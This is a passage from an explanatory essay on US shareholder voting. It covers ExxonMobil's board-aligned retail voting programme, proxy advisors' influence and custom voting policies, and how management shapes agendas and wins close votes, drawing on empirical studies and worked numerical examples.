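Shareholders who don't want to study proposals can also let the board decide for them. In September 2025, ExxonMobil launched a programme that lets retail shareholders sign up once and have their shares voted as the board recommends at every meeting, unless they opt out. SEC rules ordinarily stop a shareholder from giving voting authority for more than one annual meeting. Manifest's *ExxonMobil’s Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment* reports that SEC staff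 confirmed before the launch that they would not recommend enforcing those rules against the programme. Shareholders can apply the instruction to all votes or leave out contested director elections and certain transactions.

Davis Polk, Exxon's law firm, said the programme was a response to shareholders who found voting every year too time-consuming. Retail investors owned nearly 40% of Exxon's shares but voted only a quarter of them at the latest annual meeting. By 1 March 2026, more than 100,000 shareholders, who together held over 3% of the company's shares, had signed up, according to Bloomberg Government's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter ‘Self-Interested’ Voting Program* (2026).

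The office of New York City's comptroller, which oversees the city's pension investments, called this "robo-voting". On behalf of the police pension fund, it proposed that Exxon also offer other standing instructions. These could include a general or customised policy of voting against management, or another customised policy, according to PRI's *Board-Aligned Automatic Voting at Exxon Mobil Corporation*. Allianz Global Investors, a large asset manager, supported the proposal and called the existing programme "a setback for shareholder democracy", IPE reported. Exxon told shareholders that the proposal was "unworkable and illegal".

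Shareholders rejected the proposal in May 2026, with 76.5% against, according to ExxonMobil's *Summary of 2026 Proxy Votes* (2026). The board's recommendations therefore remained the only option. At the same meeting, shareholders approved Exxon's plan to move its legal home to Texas, with 71.2% in favour. The enrolled shares were too few to have decided either vote.

A standing instruction to follow the board is useless for detecting bad proposals, because it produces the same vote whatever the board proposes. Giving one may still be sensible for a shareholder who has no financial reason to study proposals and usually trusts the board, since they lose almost nothing by handing over the decision. Large funds also apply standing policies, but they write their own and can tell their staff to oppose the board on particular subjects.

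The effect on other shareholders depends on how many people enrol. If Exxon's institutions voted all their shares and retail shareholders kept voting a quarter of theirs, about 70% of all shares would be voted. If non-voters holding another 3% then enrolled, about 52% of the other voters would have to oppose a management proposal to defeat it, compared with 50% without the programme. If all the non-voting retail shareholders enrolled, about 71% of the other voters would have to oppose it.

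Standing instructions would help boards even more on proposals that need a majority of all outstanding shares. Not voting on these proposals has the same effect as voting against the board, so the board gains more when previously unvoted shares are enrolled and voted its way. Some shareholders might welcome that when a board is trying to end a supermajority requirement, since many such proposals fail despite having majority support. But the same instruction would help a bad merger pass, unless the shareholder had excluded such transactions.

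## How proxy advisors' recommendations become votes

Warner's shareholders voted on both items as ISS had advised, for the merger and against the executives' package. ISS and Glass Lewis are the two largest proxy advisors, firms that sell voting advice to investors. In 2016 they had about 97% of the market, and ISS alone had more than 1,600 clients and covered almost 40,000 meetings worldwide (Malenko and Malenko, 2016, *Proxy Advisory Firms*). An advisor can study a proxy statement once and spread the cost over many clients, so investors who have too little reason to study it themselves can afford some analysis.

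### From the guidelines to the ballot

An advisor writes general guidelines first and then applies them to each company. ISS, for example, scores every equity plan on its cost, its terms and the company's past grants of shares. *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress* (Jones, Vanbastelaer and Grantz, 2026) describes a rule added this year that lets ISS oppose a plan with few or no good terms, even if the plan scores well enough overall. One example of a good term is a minimum wait before staff own their shares outright.

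Suppose a company proposes a plan that breaks the new rule, and ISS recommends voting against it. This is the benchmark recommendation, the standard one for clients without a policy of their own. Most funds have a custom policy, a set of rules they work out with the advisor before proxy season. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) found from Glass Lewis's records that about 80% of funds used one. According to ISS's general counsel, custom policies covered about 86% of the shares ISS voted for clients in 2022.

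One such fund might have a rule to support any equity plan that adds less than 5% to the number of shares. The company's plan adds 3%, so the advisor's software marks the fund's ballot "for", even though ISS recommends voting "against". If the fund has turned on auto-submission, the software sends the ballot on a set date unless someone at the fund changes it first.

People at the fund have thought about equity plans in general, and an analyst at the advisor may have read this one, but perhaps nobody at the fund knows this proposal exists.

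ECGI's *Custom proxy advice and the architecture of shareholder voice* explains that a vote cast on a date other than the one set for auto-submission is a sign of manual intervention. Hu and colleagues found that funds voted manually more often at special meetings, in fights over board seats, and when an advisor opposed management. Funds without custom policies also departed from the benchmark more often when they voted manually, so manual intervention seems to have made some difference.

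Funds with custom policies often vote against the advisor's benchmark recommendations without anyone intervening. Custom recommendations differed from benchmark ones on more than 20% of ballots. On environmental, social and governance proposals, they could differ up to 50% of the time, even among votes that software submitted. Researchers have often treated disagreement with an advisor as a sign that a fund did its own research, but it may only reflect a rule the fund wrote months earlier.

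Critics call the automatic use of recommendations "robo-voting". Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026) reply in *Other People's Votes* that most investors use automation to carry out choices they made in advance, which saves their attention for the votes that matter most. This is a good defence when a fund has a settled view on an issue, such as yearly elections for directors, but a weaker one for a merger price, which no general rule can assess. Funds with custom policies do seem to shift their attention towards more important votes, since they cast a larger share of their manual votes at contentious meetings than other funds that vote manually about as often.

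### Why the raw gap can mislead

Boards get much less support when ISS opposes them. In the first half of 2026, say-on-pay proposals averaged 94.4% support where ISS backed them and 73.5% where it didn't, according to Cooley. This gap of about 21 percentage points doesn't show how many votes ISS moved, because some shareholders might have opposed the same proposals anyway.

But suppose ISS had never existed, and shareholders gave 75% support to excessive pay packages and 95% to all others. If ISS then opened and opposed exactly the excessive packages, support would be 20 percentage points lower for the packages it opposed even if it hadn't changed a single vote, because ISS and the shareholders disliked the same packages.

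Comparing institutional and retail investors helps a little in judging whether institutions follow ISS or reach the same view independently. Larcker and Tayan (2024) cite a finding by Brav and colleagues that ISS opposition was associated with a 51% difference in support among institutions but only 2% among retail investors, who are not the advisors' customers. If the proposals ISS opposed were plainly bad, retail investors might have disliked them too. But most retail investors don't study proposals, so they could have missed problems that institutions found for themselves.

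### A cutoff in ISS's rules

In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, Malenko and Shen (2016) used an old ISS rule to separate the effect of ISS's recommendations from the quality of the pay packages. In 2010 and 2011, ISS compared each company's total shareholder return (share price growth plus dividends) with the median for its industry group. If a company's return was below the median over both one year and three years, ISS examined its pay closely and was more likely to oppose it.

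Companies just below the median are much like those just above it, and which side a company falls on is largely luck. If support for executive pay drops suddenly at that cutoff, it is probably because ISS opposed the pay at more of the companies below it.

ISS opposed about 10% of pay packages just above the cutoff and 25% just below it. The effect of its opposition is then:

effect = fall in average support at the cutoff ÷ rise in the chance of ISS opposition

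Malenko and Shen estimated that ISS opposition reduced support by 25 percentage points. The chance of opposition rose by 15 points at the cutoff, which implies that average support fell there by only about 3.75 points. The fall is small because ISS still backed most companies just below the cutoff. Dividing it by 0.15 gives the estimate, because the method attributes the whole fall to the extra 15% of companies that ISS opposed. The division also magnifies errors, so a one-point error in the measured fall would put the estimate off by nearly seven points.

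The drop in support seems to have come from ISS. Support did not drop at the cutoff in 2012, when ISS no longer used the rule, or in votes on directors, to which the rule did not apply. Malenko and Shen found no sign that companies had manipulated their returns to get above the cutoff. The effect was larger at companies with many institutions that held small stakes or traded often, and these investors have the least reason to do their own research.

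The estimate applies only to pay votes in those two years at companies near the median. Malenko and Shen think it may hold more widely, because the raw gap was about the same at other companies and in later years. They also mention Bach and Metzger's study of director elections, which used a different method and also found 25%.

### Do advisors lead their clients or follow them?

Other researchers found a smaller effect. In *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, Choi, Fisch and Kahan estimated that an ISS recommendation shifts 6% to 10% of votes, after controlling for facts about the company that investors care about anyway. Malenko and Shen report that Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch (2013) could only place the effect on pay votes between 5.7% and 25%.

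The top of that range is the raw gap. Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch estimated the bottom by comparing blockholders, who own large stakes and have more reason to do their own research, with other shareholders. Roughly, if blockholders judge packages for themselves, their opposition reflects how bad the packages were, and any further opposition from smaller holders reflects the influence of ISS. This estimate is a lower bound because some blockholders may follow ISS too.

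Advisors may also be following their clients. Choi and colleagues attribute much of ISS's influence to the fact that it gathers the information its subscribers consider important. ISS has similarly defended itself by arguing that its recommendations rest on principles many investors share. *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025) presents a model in which competing advisors tailor their advice to the average investor's preferences. Even then, the votes can differ from those that fully informed investors would have cast.

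Malenko and Shen's results count against the claim that ISS and its clients reach the same conclusions separately. If they did, the raw gap in votes should be clearly larger than the causal effect of ISS's recommendation, because it would include the votes that investors would have cast against the package anyway. The two were nearly equal. Malenko and Shen suggest that ISS may apply one approach to every company, while large shareholders look at each company's circumstances.

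Clients could still agree with ISS's principles and leave it to apply them. ISS would then cause the votes, since the opposite recommendation would have produced the opposite vote, but it would be acting on views its clients already held. This would answer the complaint that ISS imposes its preferences on investors. It wouldn't help a client whose advisor had misread a pay package, because a client who doesn't read the package can't notice the mistake.

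### How good advice can make votes worse

Malenko and Malenko showed that an advisor can make votes less accurate even if it is unbiased and knows more than any of its clients. In their model, shareholders who each own one share vote on a proposal that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each can pay for private research, the advisor's recommendation, both, or neither.

Suppose there are 11 shareholders. A good proposal would raise the value of each share by $1, a bad one would lower it by $1, and rejection would leave it unchanged. A shareholder's own research gives the right answer 70% of the time. The advisor is right 80% of the time and charges what the research would cost.

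| What the 11 shareholders do | Each voter is right | The majority is right | Expected gain per share, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All do their own research | 70% | 92% | 42 cents |
| All follow the advisor | 80% | 80% | 30 cents |

Shareholders who research a vote independently make different mistakes, so the majority is usually right even when several of them are wrong. If they all follow one advisor, they all repeat its mistakes, and the majority can't correct them.

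Each shareholder can still benefit from buying the recommendation. A shareholder's vote changes the outcome only if the other ten split five to five. If those ten are either following the advisor or voting without information, a tie among them gives no new evidence about whether the advisor is right this time. The eleventh shareholder therefore does best with the source that is right more often. That shareholder's own research would have helped the group more, but most of the benefit would have gone to the other ten.

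With these numbers, the advisor would have to be right more than 92% of the time for shareholders to do better by all following it than by all doing their own research. The published version of the paper, *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019), also concludes that an advisor makes votes more informative only if its information is precise enough.

The advisor's fee can also make shareholders' decisions worse. If the advice is mediocre, shareholders as a group would gain from a fee so high that nobody bought it, so regulators who force the fee down could lead to worse votes. If the advice is excellent, shareholders would gain from a low fee. A profit-maximising advisor has no reason to choose either fee. Even an advisor that is always right may charge more than some shareholders will pay, and those shareholders may stop doing research and vote uninformed.

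All of this assumes that shareholders would do research if they couldn't buy advice. If they would otherwise vote blindly, the majority would be right half the time, and an advisor who is right 80% of the time would be a large improvement. Evidence that large funds open few company documents suggests that many votes would be blind without advice, at least on routine matters.

*The real effects of proxy advisors on the firm* tested for these effects in company data. The advisors' influence could raise shareholder value where ownership was dispersed, as the model predicts. It neither harmed nor helped value where shareholders had reason to do costly research without an advisor, so the data did not clearly show harm from lost research.

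Custom policies also make it less realistic to assume, as the model does, a single shared recommendation, because two clients of one advisor may now receive opposite advice on the same proposal. But the advice presumably still draws on much of the same research, so a factual mistake about a company could reach both clients.

### How often ISS opposes the board

Advisors' recommendations are probably not the reason that shareholders approve so much, because ISS opposes far more proposals than shareholders reject. In the sample that Babenko and colleagues studied, ISS opposed 18.5% of management's proposals between 2003 and 2015, or about 4,990, while shareholders rejected only about 810. Even if ISS had opposed all 810, about 84% of the proposals it opposed still passed.

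Director elections show the same difference. Cooley found that ISS opposed 11.6% of board candidates at Russell 3000 companies in 2026, yet hardly any received less than half the votes.

ISS opposed the pay packages of 36 companies in the S&P 500 this year, according to Maister and Sparling. Support averaged roughly 81% at the 12 companies with controlled or concentrated ownership and 56.9% at the other 24, which were widely held. Only five companies in the index lost their pay votes, so shareholders approved at least 31 of the 36 packages that ISS opposed.

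Still, ISS had opposed 21 of the 22 pay packages that won less than 70% support. As a rough guide, if its opposition still lowers support by 25 points, the 24 widely held companies would have averaged about 82% without it. Kumar and McGowan report that support in the S&P 500 averaged 90.9% up to mid-May. On that reckoning, ISS accounts for about 25 of the 34 points by which these companies fell short of the S&P 500 average, and the packages themselves account for the other nine. The 25-point estimate is 15 years old and comes from a different group of companies, so the true split could be quite different.

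Advisors therefore seem to make shareholders less compliant. But a fund that always follows ISS adds no judgement of its own on individual proposals, so its detection rate is the same as ISS's. It also repeats ISS's mistakes, such as approving a bad merger or opposing a sensible pay plan.

ISS's judgement probably has some value. Malenko and Malenko cite evidence from fights over board seats, where a recommendation for the challengers coincided with a 3.8% abnormal rise in the share price. Some of the rise may have reflected a better chance that the challengers would win, but the recommendation seemed to convey other information too.

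Advisors' rules can also affect a proposal before anyone votes. *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal, 2015) found that a substantial number of companies changed their pay programmes before the first compulsory pay votes in 2011. Such changes are useful if the advisor's rules describe good pay, but companies can also satisfy the rules without improving pay much. Before ISS tightened its test for equity plans in 2026, a plan could win its support without any term that ISS considered beneficial.

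### Pressure on the advisors

Politicians have tried to curb proxy advisors as the firms' influence has become more controversial. The SEC restricted the firms in 2020 and withdrew most of the restrictions in 2022, and three appeals courts have since issued conflicting rulings. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 calling for several federal agencies to review them, and the Labor Department issued guidance in April. Two House committees are also investigating them.

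Texas has gone further, with a law that could expose advisors to many lawsuits. At least thirteen other states have proposed similar laws. The Texas law puts heavier burdens on recommendations against management than on those for it. An advisor that wanted to avoid those burdens would have a reason to side with management, whatever it thought of the proposal.

In *Other People's Votes*, Hu and colleagues expect investors to defer more to management if proxy advisors weaken, because most would not replace the lost advice with their own research. Some large investors are trying to do that research. Jones and colleagues report that several institutions publicly broke with ISS and Glass Lewis before the 2026 season, and that large asset managers have been building their own teams and policies. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have also each split their voting staff into separate teams for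 index funds and active funds, with separate policies.

The advisors' influence may already be shrinking. Jones and colleagues compared average support for pay packages that ISS backed with support for those it opposed. At Russell 3000 companies, the gap fell from 27.7 percentage points in 2021 to 19.8 partway through the 2026 season. They also note that ISS has opposed more equity plans in recent years, but the number of plans voted down has stayed at two or three in most years.

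Neither figure is conclusive. The pay gap is a raw correlation, and it would also narrow if ISS began to oppose milder packages that other investors didn't mind. Most equity plans pass so easily that ISS could reduce support for each of them by 20 points without causing any to fail.

In October 2025 Glass Lewis announced that it would stop issuing benchmark recommendations. From the 2027 season its clients will receive only advice that follows their own policies, so investors will no longer be able to follow a single Glass Lewis view on every ballot. But advisors also offer ready-made policies on themes such as climate, and a fund could pick one, turn on auto-submission and give its votes no more attention than before.

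### AI systems that read the ballot

Large language models could make it much cheaper to study a ballot. Kumar and McGowan say investors increasingly use AI to compare directors' skills and length of service, as well as companies' disclosures. A fund that could never afford to read 10,000 proxy statements may be able to use software to read them all and suggest a vote on each item.

Hu and colleagues worry that competition between investors could push human review towards zero, because running an automated system costs far less than paying people to check it. They think some facts about a company still need human judgement, and that the biases of language models are largely unknowable. Malenko and Malenko's example also suggests that if many funds relied on the same model, they would share its mistakes, just as the 11 shareholders shared their advisor's, even if each fund believed it was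 doing its own research.

AI could also vote for individuals who own shares through a fund. Several large managers let these people choose a voting policy, but only 2% of those eligible did so in Vanguard's pilot. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose a language model that learns each person's views from questions and interviews, then estimates how likely that person is to support a proposal. The fund would add up the estimates, weighted by investment:

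estimated support = sum of (each person's share of the fund × their chance of supporting the proposal)

Suppose three people own 50%, 30% and 20% of a fund, and the model puts their chances of supporting a merger at 90%, 40% and 20%. Estimated support is 45% + 12% + 4%, or 61%. The fund could cast 61% of its votes for the merger, or all of them.

Fulay and colleagues would test such a system by comparing its predictions with real shareholders' votes. They also hope it could eventually vote as people would if they had much more time and knowledge. That would be harder to check because there would usually be no informed vote for comparison. They warn that the predictions may be less accurate for some groups than for others, and that shareholders who hand over every decision may lose interest in the companies they own.

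Hu and colleagues propose a legal minimum for investors that would ban pure robo-voting and require human judgement where a proposal warrants it. Deciding which cases a person should see is difficult, as it is with automated reviewers that check AI agents' actions. They suggest that advisors flag proposals with high stakes, real trade-offs or unusual circumstances. Advisors already offer similar alerts, but only to clients who ask for them, and those are mostly the clients who were already paying attention. Hu and colleagues would therefore send the flags to every client by default.

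## How management shapes what is voted on and when

Proxy advisors and their clients can only respond to what is on the ballot, and the board decides nearly all of it. The board chooses what to propose, how to word it and when to hold the vote, and it can sometimes structure a deal so that no vote is needed. During voting, managers can watch the count, campaign, postpone the vote or withdraw the proposal. This agenda control could produce something like the 97.0% approval rate even if every shareholder studied every proposal.

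### Choosing what to propose, and when

A company that wants a new share option plan often finds out how large investors feel before it puts the plan on the ballot. To canvass those investors, it may hire a proxy solicitation firm, whose business is to win shareholders' votes. Listokin writes in *Management Always Wins the Close Ones* (2007) that managers who think they can't win will often withdraw or change the proposal.

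Suppose a board is considering ten plans and learns from canvassing shareholders that they would reject three. It drops two and makes the third cheaper, and shareholders approve the eight that remain. The approval rate is 100%, and shareholders may well have gained from the canvassing. But the board has learned only which plans can pass, and shareholders can approve a bad plan if they don't study it.

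Timing also helps management win votes. Babenko and colleagues found that companies put more proposals to a vote after their shares had done well. Investors do less research on such companies, and ISS is more likely to support their proposals. In slides from 2019, they also linked proposals to restrictions on short selling, which slow the effect of bad news on the share price. They called the evidence of opportunism suggestive. A company may also have innocent reasons to seek approval after its shares have done well, since selling new shares raises more money when the price is high.

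The board also sets the record date for the vote. Large investors often lend their shares for a fee, and the vote goes with the shares, so an investor who wants to vote must recall them before that date. Research by Fos and Holderness, which Babenko and colleagues cite, found that companies often announce the record date after it has passed, when it is too late to recall the shares.

Managers can also propose their own version of a change that shareholders want. Cuñat, Lü and Wu, in *Managerial Response to Shareholder Empowerment*, studied changes in state law that made shareholders' votes binding on majority voting, the rule that directors must win a majority to be elected. Managers responded by introducing majority voting themselves, and shareholders then made fewer proposals for it. But the managers' versions tended to include provisions that left managers with more control.

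### Putting several changes in one proposal

Bundling means asking for a single vote on several changes. Suppose a board wants to end a supermajority requirement, which would add $3 to the value of each share, and to lengthen directors' terms, which would subtract $1. In separate votes, well-informed shareholders would approve the first change and reject the second, gaining $3 per share. If the board combines the two, the same shareholders would approve the package and gain only $2. Studying the proposal more closely wouldn't help them, because approving both changes is still better than rejecting both. An AI agent that asked for one approval covering both a useful command and a risky one would put its user in the same position.

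In the United States, the SEC limits bundling by requiring the proxy card to identify each separate matter and let shareholders vote on each one. In 2013 the hedge fund Greenlight Capital sued Apple under this requirement for combining several charter amendments in one proposal. Greenlight supported the amendment on majority voting for directors but opposed the one that would have stopped the board from issuing preferred shares without shareholders' approval. A federal judge blocked the vote, and Apple dropped the proposal.

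The rule can't split every matter into separate votes. A merger agreement sets the price, the form of payment and the conditions for closing, and shareholders must accept or reject the whole agreement. A say-on-pay vote covers salaries, bonuses and share awards together, so a shareholder who objects to one award must decide whether it is bad enough to vote against the whole package.

### Structuring a deal to avoid a vote

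Time's managers avoided a shareholder vote in 1989 by paying cash instead of issuing shares. A buyer can also avoid a vote by paying partly in cash, because the stock exchanges' rule on when a vote is required depends on how many new shares the buyer issues.

For example, a company with 100 million shares wants to buy a business worth 25 million of them. If it pays entirely in shares, it must issue new shares equal to 25% of its existing ones and hold a vote. If it pays cash in place of 6 million of the new shares, it issues 19%, which is below the 20% threshold, so its shareholders don't vote on the purchase even though it is just as large.

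Li, Liu and Wu (2018), in *Vote Avoidance and Shareholder Voting in Mergers and Acquisitions*, found signs that buyers deliberately issue fewer new shares than the 20% of existing shares that would require a shareholder vote. In 5,223 American deals from 1995 to 2015 in which the buyer paid at least partly in shares, those that mixed shares and cash clustered just below 20%. There was no cluster among deals paid for only in shares, where buyers couldn't use cash to reduce the number issued.

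Li and colleagues then compared all-share deals that needed a vote with mixed deals that stayed below 20% but would probably have needed one if the buyer had paid only in shares. When the deals were announced, share returns were about 3 percentage points lower for the buyers that avoided a vote. For the average buyer, worth $3.2 billion, that is about $96 million. Buyers that avoided a vote also offered premiums at least 12% higher.

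The comparison doesn't prove that avoiding the vote caused the losses. Buyers were more likely to avoid a vote if they had few institutional shareholders, or if they had plenty of cash flow but few good ways to invest it. Such companies might make poor acquisitions even if they had to hold a vote.

A second comparison better isolates the effect. In an all-share deal, the number of new shares depends on bargaining with the seller and on how many of the target's options and convertible securities turn into shares, so the buyer can't fully control whether a deal near the threshold ends up at 19% or 21%. Li and colleagues found that announcement returns were 4.3 percentage points higher where a vote was required, mainly at companies with many institutional shareholders. Shareholders rarely reject these deals, so the gain presumably comes from managers choosing better targets or paying less when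 they expect a vote.

Buyers can have good reasons to avoid a shareholder vote. The target's value can change while the buyer waits, and individual shareholders may not understand a complicated purchase. Buyers were more likely to avoid votes on the largest deals, where delay could be most costly. But investors responded less favorably to deals without a vote than to deals with one. They should have responded more favorably if speed and expertise were the main effect of avoiding votes.

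These buyers also prepared to avoid the vote. In the year before the deal, they issued more shares, paid less to shareholders and held more cash than similar companies. Their chief executives were more likely to leave after the merger than those at buyers that had held a vote. In 2015 Nasdaq asked whether the threshold should rise, perhaps to 25%. Li and colleagues would instead require a vote on every large acquisition, regardless of how the buyer pays.

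Fewer votes did not seem to harm the shareholders of companies being sold. *How Shareholder Approval Rules Affect the Forms of Mergers* (2017) examines a Delaware law that made it easier to complete a takeover through a tender offer, in which the bidder buys shares directly from their owners. Tender offers became more common and votes became less common, yet premiums for Delaware targets rose relative to targets elsewhere. A tender offer still needs enough shareholders to agree to sell, whereas the shareholders of a buyer that stays below 20% have no such choice.

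### What managers can do during the vote

Managers usually know how a vote is going before anyone else. From 15 days before an annual meeting, Broadridge sends the company a daily report on the votes received, and the report may show which large investors have yet to vote. Managers can therefore see a defeat coming and try to prevent it. Opponents generally don't get this information, so they may not know they are close to winning.

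Management can campaign for a proposal by sending shareholders more material or hiring a solicitation firm to telephone them, at about $4.50 to $6.50 for each extra call. The company pays for this, while opponents must spend their own money on a campaign that other shareholders can benefit from without contributing.

Managers can also gain time to campaign by adjourning the meeting. On 28 May 2009, shareholders of Jarden Corporation, an American maker of household goods, elected directors, approved the auditors and passed a proposal allowing the annual meeting to be adjourned. Jarden then delayed the vote on a new share plan by a week, presumably because the plan was short of votes. The plan passed on 4 June by a margin of less than 0.3%.

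Adjourning a meeting can be reasonable if it lacks a quorum, the minimum number of shares that must be represented, or if shareholders need time to study a merger. Companies can also adjourn the vote on one item after completing the others, as Jarden did. ISS opposes nearly all proposals to allow adjournment because of the opportunity they give managers, and about half of these proposals fail.

Managers at Peerless Systems adjourned a vote on shares for a stock option plan when the proposal seemed about to fail. They contacted shareholders who were likely to support it, and then won the vote. According to Listokin, a Delaware court held that this frustrated shareholders' voting rights and breached the managers' duties unless they had a compelling justification.

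Managers may also use business ties to win votes. When Hewlett-Packard bought its rival Compaq in 2002, opponents accused its managers of threatening to withdraw investment banking work from Deutsche Bank unless the bank's asset management arm supported the deal. A court found too little evidence for the claim.

As a last resort, management can withdraw the proposal. This avoids a recorded defeat and lets the company try again later, perhaps with a few changes or after a better year.

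### Why narrow wins and losses should be about equally common

Babenko and colleagues looked for signs of this influence in the results of close votes. If nobody can control the exact result, whether a proposal gets 49.9% or 50.1% depends on small accidents, such as which investor remembered to vote. The number of proposals should then change smoothly with the level of support, with about as many just below the pass mark as just above it.

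Boards' skill in choosing proposals that are likely to pass shouldn't cause a jump in the number of results at the pass mark. It would make 80% support more common than 20%, but a board can't predict weeks ahead that one proposal will get 50.1% and another 49.9%. Even if managers knew how 90% of the shares would be voted, uncertainty about the other 10% would smooth out the distribution of results near the pass mark.

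In the actual results, about 3.5 management proposals narrowly passed for every one that narrowly failed. The ratios in the table are calculated from Babenko and colleagues' estimates.

| Management proposals, 2003–2015 | Narrow passes per narrow failure |
|---|---|
| All | 3.5 |
| Share issues | 6.3 |
| Removing takeover defences | 2.1 |
| Company sent shareholders extra material | 5.1 |
| Company sent no extra material | 2.8 |
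| Adjournment was on the ballot | 8.5 |
| Adjournment was not on the ballot | 3.2 |

The jump is smallest for proposals to remove takeover defences. Boards sometimes make these only because shareholders have pressed them to, so managers probably don't fight hard for them. The jump is largest where the company could adjourn, but the 8.5 is imprecise because there were few close votes in that group. Companies that expected a close vote may also have been more likely to put adjournment on the ballot, so the table doesn't show exactly how much each tactic achieved.

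The jump remains among companies that neither adjourned their meetings nor sent shareholders extra material, so managers must have other methods. Babenko and colleagues could not observe all of them.

Withdrawals explain only part of the shortage of narrow failures. Within 5 percentage points of the pass mark, there were about 257 fewer failures and 171 more passes than a smooth curve would predict. Withdrawing proposals that were about to lose would reduce the number of failures but would not add passes, so some would-be failures apparently became passes.

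Babenko and colleagues drew that curve from results further from the pass mark, where managers have less reason to intervene. They then estimated the share of narrow defeats that managers had averted:

share altered = (expected narrow failures − actual narrow failures) ÷ expected narrow failures

If the curve predicts 100 failures just below the pass mark and only 35 occur, the share altered is 65%. Their estimate is roughly the same, with a margin of error from 52% to 76%. In a 2023 revision, Babenko and colleagues put it at over 60%. The share was 76% at companies with low institutional ownership and 33% at those with high, which suggests that managers find it harder to change the result when large investors are watching.

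These figures apply only to proposals close to the pass mark. If all 257 missing failures had occurred, the overall approval rate would have been about 96% instead of 97%, so rescuing close votes explains very little of the high approval rate. It could still have a wider effect. Listokin points out that shareholders who expect managers to win every close vote have less reason to campaign against a proposal.

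### How other studies compare

Listokin had found an even larger jump in votes held between 1997 and 2004. Among proposals that needed a simple majority of the votes cast, 47 won by less than one percentage point and only 5 lost by that little. (The draft's introduction gives 33 wins instead of 47, but the jump is large either way.) Until 2003, the rules let brokers vote without their clients' instructions, which may have helped managers win close votes, although Listokin doubted that this was the main reason.

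The two studies disagree about which companies win more close votes. Listokin found no link with governance quality, but found that large companies did better, perhaps because they could hire better solicitors. Babenko and colleagues found a larger jump at small companies and at those with less independent boards. Their sample had about twice as many proposals and covered later years, but neither difference clearly explains the disagreement.

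Listokin also considered whether the people counting the votes favour management. The company chooses who tabulates the votes and when the polls close, and votes can be invalid for technical reasons. Excluding a few "no" votes would explain why managers so often win by tiny margins. He had no direct evidence that this happens regularly, and the narrow wins could also result from a determined telephone campaign.

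Managers usually want to defeat shareholder proposals. In a 2019 study discussed by Babenko and colleagues, Laurent Bach and Daniel Metzger found that more of these proposals narrowly failed than chance would explain. According to Li and colleagues, Bach and Metzger estimated in an earlier version that 11% of the closely contested proposals that failed would have passed without managers' influence.

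Babenko and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 8,048 shareholder proposals. They estimated about 1.4 narrow failures for every narrow pass, a much smaller imbalance than for management's own proposals. Most shareholder proposals are only advisory, so managers lose less if one passes. The imbalance appeared only in governance proposals. Listokin found no imbalance among shareholder proposals, but his sample was only about a third as large, so he could have missed a small imbalance.

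Managers can't withdraw a shareholder's proposal. The imbalance in those votes is further evidence that they have other ways to change close results.

### What share prices suggest about the proposals

Managers' influence might be good for shareholders if it saved good proposals from failing. To test this, Babenko and colleagues measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's return that movements in the wider market don't explain. Investors seemed pleased when these proposals failed, since the abnormal return over the seven trading days around the meeting was 5.3% when management lost by less than one percentage point, compared with about −1.2% when it won by less than one point.

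The 5.3% estimate is uncertain. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and it falls to about 3% when the test includes votes decided by up to two points. In an earlier version of the research, Babenko, Choi and Sen (2018) found a return in the same direction after a narrow failure, but of only about 1.5%.

This comparison doesn't cleanly measure the effect of passing a proposal either, because the study's main finding is that managers often decide close votes. If luck decided them, companies on either side of the pass mark would be alike, and any difference in returns would come from passing the proposal. But proposals that narrowly passed were more likely to come from small companies and to have ISS against them, so the two groups already differed before the vote.

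Babenko and colleagues argue that the direction of the price change is still informative. Suppose a share would be worth $100 without a proposal and $95 with it, and investors think the proposal has an 80% chance of passing. The share trades at $96 before the vote. The price then rises by $4 if the proposal fails and falls by $1 if it passes. A proposal that raised the share's value would move the price the other way in each case, whatever chance of passing investors had given it. The example also shows why returns after narrow wins were small, since investors already expected management to win.

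However, investors might buy the shares after a defeat even if the proposal was harmless, because they conclude that shareholders can stand up to the board or that a better board is on its way. The gap of about 6.5 percentage points between narrow losses and narrow wins is a lot for a typical share plan to cost a company, so this reaction may explain part of it.

Babenko and colleagues also divided 250 close votes by how likely managers were to have influenced them, based on the type of company and proposal. Defeats barely raised share prices where influence was unlikely, but raised them by 6 to 7 percentage points more where it was likely. This fits the idea that managers mainly save bad proposals from defeat. But defeats were also more surprising where influence was likely, which would move prices more even if the proposals in both groups were equally bad.

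### Why shareholders might approve more when proposals are worse

Babenko and colleagues also built a model in which managers' influence raises the approval rate and leaves shareholders worse off. A manager knows whether a project is good for shareholders and whether it benefits her personally. She proposes every good project, but she proposes a bad one only if it benefits her. Shareholders have some information about each project, but it can be wrong. If they are about to reject a proposal, the manager can try to change the result, though trying has a downside for her.

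Suppose shareholders have heard bad things about ten proposals. Four are good and would each gain shareholders $10 million, while six are bad and would each lose them $10 million. The manager benefits personally from all six bad proposals and two of the good ones. She fights only for those eight, because the other two aren't worth the trouble to her.

| What shareholders do | Manager has no influence | Manager can overturn 90% of the rejections she fights |
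|---|---|---|
| Reject all ten | $0 | −$36 million |
| Approve all ten | −$20 million | −$20 million |

Without the manager's influence, shareholders reject all ten proposals and lose nothing. With it, voting no blocks few of the bad proposals but does block the two good ones that she won't fight for, so shareholders do better to approve everything. Her influence raises the approval rate from 0% to 100% and leaves shareholders $20 million worse off, even though they know exactly what she is doing.

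The model can also give the opposite result. If influencing a vote takes so much effort that the manager does it only for good proposals, shareholders gain from her influence. Share prices should then fall when a proposal fails. In the data they rose, so Babenko and colleagues favour the first version.

The model shows that a high approval rate can coexist with poor proposals, but not that most approved proposals are poor. It also treats all shareholders as a single investor who understands the manager's incentives. Few real shareholders would reason through those incentives, and they might approve just as many proposals out of rational apathy.

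### Whether campaigning informs voters

Managers usually know more about the company than its shareholders do, so their campaigns could lead to better votes. Babenko and colleagues read the extra material that companies filed before votes decided by less than one percentage point. About 35% of the filings explained the proposal further or gave new information, and 29% repeated arguments for it. In 10%, managers agreed to small changes, such as issuing fewer shares. In those cases, shareholders' opposition improved the proposal even though it later passed.

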